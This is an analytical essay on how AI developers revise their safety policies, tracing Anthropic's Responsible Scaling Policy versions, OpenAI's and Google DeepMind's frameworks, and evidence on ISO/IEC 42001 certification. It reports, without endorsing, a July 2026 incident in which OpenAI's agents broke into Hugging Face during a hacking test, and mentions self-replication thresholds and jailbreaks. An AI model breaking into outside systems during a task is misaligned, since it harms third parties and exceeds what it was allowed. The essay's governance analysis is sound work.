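These figures measure only capability. A system that completes tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the system can access, what safeguards surround it, who wants to misuse it, and whether it tends to exceed its instructions. For example, Alder's restricted credential gives its agent access to only one repository, however long the agent can work without help. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, as in Alder's worst month, which came after it connected an unchanged agent to its customers' ticketing systems.

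Reviews triggered by events or capabilities solve part of the timing problem. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a new risk assessment when a company proposes a significant change. This would have covered the ticketing connection if Alder had recognised it as significant. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for comprehensive tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, or six months of improvements made after initial training.

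Anthropic gives a ninefold gain in a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit triggers testing first. If progress runs twice as fast (an 81-fold gain in a year), a fourfold gain takes only 3.8 months, and testing happens more than two months before the six-month limit.

Such a trigger can start a review on time, but the review may still finish too late. METR published its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 5 November 2026, but its conclusion concerned the models that existed on 15 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biological work, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

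A triggered review also depends on somebody noticing that the trigger applies, as with Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models. Fixed-date reviews have their faults, but they don't require anyone to recognise a danger first, so a sensible company would keep both kinds.

### How labs leave room for research

Developers can narrow a rule so that it covers fewer dangers. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard for its third safety level. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The security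 team could therefore concentrate on outside criminals. But if a skilled employee stole the model, the company could still truthfully report that it had met its standard. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put the safeguards into effect, when failing to keep a commitment would have caused it the most trouble.

Companies can also write separate documents for separate purposes. Anthropic focuses its Responsible Scaling Policy on the dangers it considers most important and deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. This keeps legal concerns out of a text meant for researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company has one submission for the law and another "for real". If that is right, the law may not cover the promises that outsiders care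 about most.

Labs have good reason to set lighter rules for experiments than for release, because a researcher testing whether a filter stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon needs access to a model that can explain it. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required intensive red-teaming before general release but allowed internal use, safety testing and access by trusted users under access controls and monitoring. The exemption is risky if the danger comes from the research itself, for example when a model helps to train its successor and passes on a fault that nobody has noticed.

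In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The rule restricts research more than sales. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is short, but anyone with access to the records could check whether the company had waited, which they could not do for a rule about "adequate" safeguards.

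Safety margins let researchers work freely between tests. Anthropic's first policy used a margin of six times the effective compute, meaning that tests should give a warning while a model is still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. If developers test again after every fourfold increase, they will run the next test before the model becomes dangerous, and nobody has to inspect every experiment in between. This works only if someone can predict how much more training a dangerous ability would take, and an ability that appeared suddenly could emerge between tests without warning. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on rough predictions, arguing that abilities were improving smoothly. The updated policy required only informal estimates.

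Documented exceptions let a company depart from its plans as long as it says so. Under the current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the protections described in a Risk Report or track and report any noteworthy departure, usually in a later report. Engineers can then replace a failing safeguard immediately, although outsiders may not hear about it for months. Exceptions can also lead to looser rules. Anthropic missed its three-month testing deadline by three days and then extended the interval to six months. The extra time may have been worthwhile, since hurried tests are of little use, but the longer limit also makes another breach much less likely even if the company tests no faster.

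Some clauses depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's promises to delay models apply only when it is clearly ahead or when its rivals are careful too. If a competitor introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the danger has really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

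With these clauses, a careful company doesn't have to lose to a careless one, but its safety depends on what it believes about companies whose safeguards it can't inspect. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. If two companies each wrongly suspect the other of cutting corners, both could relax their rules in good faith.

Finally, labs can amend their policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the first policy, the board was also involved in approving tests. Anthropic ended this in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often, which is a good reason to let the people who run the tests choose the methods.

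Board approval is more useful for limits, since directors are less attached to a particular launch than the team behind it. But directors also answer to shareholders, and Anthropic's shares have traded on a stock exchange since November 2026. The company has to publish an amended policy by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic's policy does not delay looser rules. A simple improvement would be to apply stricter rules at once and looser ones after, say, three months. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it could not relax one for a model that was ready to launch.

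### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has used most of these devices, and its policy has changed nine times if the first version counts as a change.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Fewer prescribed methods, longer testing interval, new threshold for automated research |
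| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the unconditional pledge; Risk Reports and a roadmap of public goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; freedom to pause stated explicitly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
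| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment. Anthropic's system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The pledge remained through the policy changes of 2024 and 2025. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

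Most of Anthropic's 2024 changes concerned methods. The company stopped prescribing particular tests and instead required its staff to argue, with evidence, that a model was still well short of a threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss a new danger and might also raise an alarm long before there was any real danger.

The same update also changed a limit. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. The 2024 version made this ability a checkpoint that prompted further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that the level of ability it had first considered justified the third safety level. The company may simply have learned more about the danger, but an outsider reading the changelog would have had difficulty telling such a correction from a relaxation made for convenience.

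Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic's explanation began with the old policy's successes. The policy had pushed staff to develop better filters against misuse, and other developers had adopted similar policies. The company then gave three reasons for abandoning the old structure.

The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. The company took precautions anyway. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act too, but because it couldn't be sure a threshold had been crossed, it persuaded hardly anyone.

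Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for automated research suggests that this was not just an excuse. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. The current threshold requires progress to run at double the earlier rate. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below the threshold or well above it.

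Experts interpret such evidence differently. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold had apparently been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

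Ambiguity is a good reason to change how a company decides whether a model has crossed a line, but a weaker reason to change what the company does afterwards. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and made it a rule to count doubtful cases as crossings, as it had been doing in practice. That would have been a heavy burden if the doubts never went away, which bears on the company's other reasons.

The second was that governments had begun to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety rules. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the requirements loosely enough to be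 sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Competition connects these reasons. Anthropic feared that if one developer paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace and that developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a prediction about what rivals would do. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before finding out whether a pause would have the feared effect, or whether a well-publicised one might lead others to slow down too.

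The critics' case is also stronger because some safeguards are impossible. A promise not to build something until it is safe matters most when nobody yet knows how to make it safe. If the promise ends whenever the safeguards prove too difficult, it doesn't cover those cases.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic had originally promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to keep its commitments. A critic in the essay's LessWrong discussion replied that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, and called the move to a conditional one "massive".

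The company had reserved the right to amend the policy, so it broke no rule by doing so. But employees, customers and legislators had reason to rely on the pledge, and an amendment clause doesn't make a pledge meaningless. Readers should judge such a promise partly by how easily the company can withdraw it.

In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers to release and relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company. He still gave it credit for saying so, because breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later. His objection is stronger than the complaint about a broken promise, since it would apply even if nobody had been misled. A requirement to write down its argument may not stop a company that has convinced itself of a bad one, but a fixed rule can.

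The later amendments tightened some requirements and loosened others. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought fit, which it could already do. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in reviews. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information had become so sensitive. It also required the company to publicly disclose its redactions.

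Anthropic has since slowed some of its work, although no rule required it to. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy framework for the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for going slowly enough to be safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

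These steps count against the view that the company dropped its pledge in order to go as fast as possible. A flexible policy allowed a delay that no threshold had required. But outsiders can't plan around delays that depend on the company's judgement, and Amodei's promise to stop applies only if Anthropic changes its mind. The old pledge was supposed to work even if the company's leaders were too optimistic.

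### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI loosened different parts of its framework in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and added the clause on competitors. Unless OpenAI invokes that clause, its rule for halting development at the Critical level applies regardless of what its rivals do. On paper, that rule is now a firmer commitment than Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind's recent revisions have mostly added to its framework. In April 2026, it began tracking lower capability levels, which reduces the timing problem because the company can start preparing safeguards before it needs them. This change does not settle what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time.

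Anthropic changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI changed which dangers have thresholds, and Google DeepMind added lower thresholds. Counting only the number of revisions would miss these differences and make Anthropic look the least reliable, partly because it publishes a detailed log of its changes.

The timing of a revision also matters. When OpenAI announced its rewrite in August 2026, it could have changed the definition of Critical before deciding whether GPT-6 Astra met it, but it assessed the model under the existing definition.

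## What is known about AI companies' own compliance

OpenAI's choice to judge Astra by the definition it already had is evidence about one company on one occasion. To find out whether written procedures change how AI companies behave in general, researchers need evidence from many companies, and preferably some measure of harm. For ISO/IEC 42001, they have so far published interviews, an opinion survey and two case studies, none of which measured whether anyone's AI became safer.

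### How many organisations hold a certificate

There is no reliable count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to obtain a certificate. In April, BSI (2026) wrote that only a small number of organisations had one. Both had a reason to make certificates sound rare, since BCG was advertising its own and BSI was announcing one it had just awarded to Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity firm. BCG's claim also doesn't show how many organisations had been certified by then. Still, the total is probably very small compared with the million or more organisations that use ISO 9001.

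Public registers don't settle whether AI companies' claims to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 are true. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on such claims, describes a search of more than 9,000 records in the United Kingdom Accreditation Service's register. The search found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI had announced nine months earlier that the service had accredited it for that standard. IAF CertSearch, the international database, doesn't let users list certificates by certification body, so a researcher has to know about a certificate before looking it up.

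CEPA dates BSI's British accreditation to January 2026, but BSI's own announcement, which is better evidence, is dated 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025).

The dates matter because certificates were on sale before the rules for awarding them were complete.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| September 2024 | The American accreditation body ANAB accredits Schellman |
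| November 2024 | AWS announces its certificate from Schellman |
| December 2024 | The Dutch accreditation body RvA accredits BSI |
| January 2025 | Anthropic announces its certificate from Schellman |
| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certification bodies |
| November 2025 | BSI announces its British accreditation |
| March 2026 | BSI announces its accreditation by ANAB |

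*LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, says evidence on adoption "remains thin" because accredited certification started late. AWS and Anthropic announced their certificates within four months of their auditor's accreditation, when accreditation bodies still had only more general rules to apply. Tesseract Academy points out that customers can't tell such early certificates from later ones unless they know the dates, though it doesn't consider the early ones worthless.

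It advises customers to ask a supplier for the certificate number, the certification body's name and the date that body was accredited for this standard. It also advises them to ask for the statement of applicability, or at least a list of the controls the supplier has excluded. OpenAI displays its badge without naming a certification body, so its customers would first have to ask who awarded it.

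With so few certificates, researchers can detect certification's effect only on fairly common problems. To detect a 20 per cent reduction in incidents, they would need about 350 incidents among the uncertified organisations. In a comparison of 100 certified organisations with 100 similar uncertified ones, that is an average of 3.5 incidents per uncertified organisation. This rate is realistic for wrong answers from a chatbot but not for serious accidents.

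Certified organisations may also have differed from uncertified ones before certification. CEPA expects large companies to absorb the cost of certification easily and small vendors to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. If certificates go mostly to companies with money and experienced compliance staff, the selection problem will be worse.

### What people expect from the standard

BSI interviewed 16 people, including compliance officers, engineers and information security managers, at organisations that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early. In *Lessons from businesses adopting the world’s first AI Management System standard*, Adams groups the benefits they described under five headings: customer trust, a benchmark for good practice, help in finding gaps, efficiency, and preparation for regulation.

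Some of these benefits were hopes rather than results. Most of the organisations thought they would probably seek certification as the standard matured, which suggests that many did not yet have a certificate to reassure customers with. The efficiency gains would come largely from automating repetitive work with AI, which a company can do without a management system. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in favourable answers.

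One reported benefit could plausibly improve safety. Interviewees valued the standard as a checklist for reviewing their AI systems and identifying uses of AI they might otherwise have overlooked. Adams presents this as a way to find business opportunities, but it would also help companies manage risk, because they can't assess a system their managers don't know about.

In *Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System*, Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues (2025) surveyed 44 people who work in logistics in Brazil, nearly two thirds of them in the state of Pará, using an online form over six months. Respondents rated 15 possible benefits from 0 to 10 for their relevance to efficient logistics under the standard. Customer satisfaction came first, ahead of operational efficiency, incentives for innovation, company image and competitive advantage. Effective risk management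 was in the lowest of four groups of benefits.

The researchers sent the form to logistics professionals, whether or not their employers had adopted ISO/IEC 42001. They took the 15 benefits from earlier publications, including research on energy management, indicators for comparing cities, and the risk of oil spills at sea. Many of these publications concerned other standards, so respondents were judging whether benefits claimed for those standards sounded relevant to ISO/IEC 42001.

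The ranking method, known as TOPSIS, can also make small differences look large. It compares each benefit with the best and worst ratings in the set. If *b* is a benefit's distance from the best ratings and *w* its distance from the worst, the score is:

*w* / (*b* + *w*)

Suppose all the respondents agree and give three benefits ratings of 9.1, 9.0 and 8.9. The benefits would score 1, 0.5 and 0, because the middle rating is halfway between the other two. Ratings of 9, 5 and 1 would produce the same scores. In the actual survey, the researchers gave half the weight to people with more than 20 years' experience, which complicates the calculation but doesn't remove the problem. A benefit can come first even if nobody has received it or thinks it much more relevant than the benefit that came last.

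Mazzinghy and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to this sample and concern perceptions. They still conclude that adopting the standard promotes better processes and lower costs, which a survey of opinions can't establish. A better approach, which they suggest for future work, is to follow companies over time as they put the standard into practice.

### A hospital measured against the standard

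*Managing Risk and Quality of AI in Healthcare* (Ranjbar, Mork and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap analysis at one organisation, Akershus University Hospital in Norway. A group with expertise in medicine, AI, law, information security and other fields compared the hospital's existing practice with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The researchers submitted the paper in November 2023, a month before the standard came out, and cited its final draft. They therefore couldn't have studied the effects of the published standard, and didn't claim to.

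One study found that hospitals already do much of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Many Norwegian hospitals follow ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, and most hospitals have procedures for assessing risks, reporting incidents and reviewing their own performance. The larger gaps were in developing and testing AI systems and in the data those systems depend on.

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes, mainly for administration and finance. The codes are known to have limited accuracy, which does little harm in budgeting. But if a developer treats them as the correct answers when training or testing an AI system, the system may learn the errors and the tests may not reveal them.

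Hospitals also tend to report clinical and technical incidents in separate systems, although an AI failure can be both. A doctor might report a missed tumour in one system while a technician records a software update in the other, and nobody would connect the two. Ranjbar and colleagues recommend combining the reports.

These are specific weaknesses that could affect patients, so the exercise is good evidence that the standard can help an organisation find problems, but it doesn't show whether the hospital fixed them. Four of the seven researchers worked for DNV, a Norwegian company whose business includes certification, although they declared no conflict of interest.

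The hospital study is also relevant to the concern about rigid procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to keep improving, but under the EU's rules for medical devices, an update to medical software may count as a significant change and need new certification. A hospital that finds a fault in its AI may therefore have to wait for approval before installing a fix.

### TVS and its AI assistant

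*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) follows TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics firm that was partway through adopting the standard. The company had built an AI assistant called Sidekick that answers employees' questions from the company's documents and computer code. Three of the paper's six authors were affiliated with the company.

TVS already had management systems for quality, information security, health and safety, and other subjects. It compared them with ISO/IEC 42001 and found that the areas needing the most work were AI risks, monitoring and continual improvement.

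The company could build on its existing method of scoring likelihood and impact to assess AI risks, but it worried that its assessments would go out of date. Its AI team therefore began collecting research on the performance, safety and regulation of language models, and shared it with staff through Sidekick.

TVS monitored the number of messages and users, response times, and messages per session. Employees sent more than 500 prompts in the first two months, March and April 2025, and more than 250 in the next two. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe this as continued use, though use appears to have fallen. On the slowest dates, responses took an average of 46 seconds.

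To improve Sidekick, TVS interviewed 24 members of its IT department. Sixteen praised the tool's ability to find information, and 13 wanted more technical detail, especially about programs in an old language with little documentation. Eight raised concerns, including job security, distrust of AI and possible disclosure of clients' information. TVS used the answers to plan further development.

The case shows that a company can extend its existing management systems to AI and use them to collect and act on complaints. The monitoring covered only use and speed, so it gives no information about safety. The message count, for example, includes confident wrong answers as well as correct ones. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the figures as a starting point and suggest adding ways to report safety incidents. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide what to measure, so a company that measured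 only message counts would probably still conform.

TVS could have measured an outcome fairly cheaply. Suppose that experts had checked a random sample of Sidekick's answers before the new management system and another sample afterwards, and that the true error rate had fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. For the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect as in the calculation for incidents, each sample needs *n* answers:

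0.05*n* = 2.8 × √(0.1375*n*), so *n* ≈ 430

That is fewer answers than employees requested in the first two months. TVS might have switched to a better language model in the meantime, so the result would still need careful interpretation. The company could have reduced this problem by introducing the new procedures in one department first and comparing it with the others. Evidence about ordinary errors is therefore scarce even though it wouldn't be very hard to collect.

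TVS adopted ISO/IEC 42001 partly to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The paper calls ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard, but the European Commission has since found it unsuitable for that role.

### How opinions turned into results

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites both the Brazilian survey and the Norwegian hospital study as reporting "operational benefits following ISO 42001 implementation", and lists gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Neither study examined an implementation. In Brazil, respondents rated benefits drawn largely from research on other standards, and in Norway, a working group listed what a hospital still lacked.

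Someone who read only this later summary could easily believe that researchers in two industries had independently confirmed that the standard works. When a certification body or consultant cites research on the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001, readers may want to check whether anyone compared results before and after adoption.

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad and colleagues analysed more than 1,200 reported AI incidents and sorted the failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such classification, so one certified company might count every wrong answer as an incident while another counts only harm to customers. Shared categories could help researchers compare incidents across companies, although a public database can include only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

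### Promises kept and broken

Evidence about lab safety policies comes mostly from the policy documents, and a good policy doesn't prove that the developer follows it. If one developer promises ten precautions and takes eight, while another promises four and takes all four, someone grading the policies would prefer the first developer's, but someone counting broken promises would prefer the second developer, even though it takes half as many precautions.

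Vague wording distorts the comparison further. If researchers leave out the many commitments too vague to check, they judge each company only on its more specific promises, the ones outsiders can catch it breaking. A company that promises "regular" tests can hardly ever be late, whereas Anthropic could be three days late because it had promised a test every three months.

Anthropic itself disclosed that lapse and its replacement of some prescribed tests. Such disclosures are useful, but they cover missed deadlines and replaced tests, which are obvious to the staff involved. A team that tests on time without trying very hard has no missed deadline to report and may not realise that its work was poor.

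AWS and IBM both publicised audits that found no nonconformities, but published audit results are biased. Companies have little reason to announce that their auditors found serious faults, so the public might hear mainly about clean audits even if most audits found faults.

### What an accident can show

An accident can reveal weaknesses that a company would not have published voluntarily. Surve and colleagues applied their method for adding detail to ISO/IEC 42001 audits to an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then began pulling over, as programmed, with the pedestrian still underneath.

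The vehicle had lost track of the pedestrian's position, its software chose a dangerous response to a situation nobody had planned for, and remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Investigators also found failings in how the company communicated about the accident and reported it. An audit finding such as "inadequate monitoring" could refer to the sensors, the control software or the remote staff, and each would need a different remedy. Surve and colleagues therefore assign every finding to a particular part of the system or to its governance.

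The accident happened before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so it can't show whether a certified company would have done better. The researchers sensibly marked a practice as not assessed when the public record didn't establish that Cruise had it, because the company might have had internal evidence that it hadn't disclosed.

The same caution applies to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The danger came from the test itself, and OpenAI's framework does not require safeguards for a High model until release. A developer could therefore follow the framework and still not protect outsiders well enough during earlier tests.

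A break-in of this kind could happen because staff ignored adequate rules or because the rules themselves were too weak. Closer supervision would help only in the first case. The new requirements OpenAI adopted in August suggest that it considered at least some of its existing rules too weak.

Certification would have obliged OpenAI to correct the cause of the break-in only if the company was certified at the time and the test was within the certificate's scope. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the scope includes experimental models. Without that information, neither the break-in nor OpenAI's recovery from it is good evidence of how well certification works.

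Sceptics of written safety systems can point out that OpenAI, a wealthy developer with a detailed safety policy, let a test harm another company. Defenders can reply that OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards in response.

The sceptics are right about prevention. Keeping a hacking test away from other companies' systems is a basic responsibility, whatever the framework required. The defenders have a reasonable case on correction, because delaying training hurts a company that is racing its competitors. However, a break-in at another company is hard to keep secret, so OpenAI might have stopped to fix the problem even without a safety policy. A fault that the company found through its own procedures and corrected before anyone outside noticed would be stronger evidence that the procedures work.

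An independent reviewer with access to internal records could look for such cases, and could also check whether anyone assessed the risks of each hacking test before it began and whether the agents had access to anything they didn't need. Anthropic's annual outside review comes closest to this, but it covers only procedure, so it couldn't show whether the protections around a test were strong enough to contain the model.
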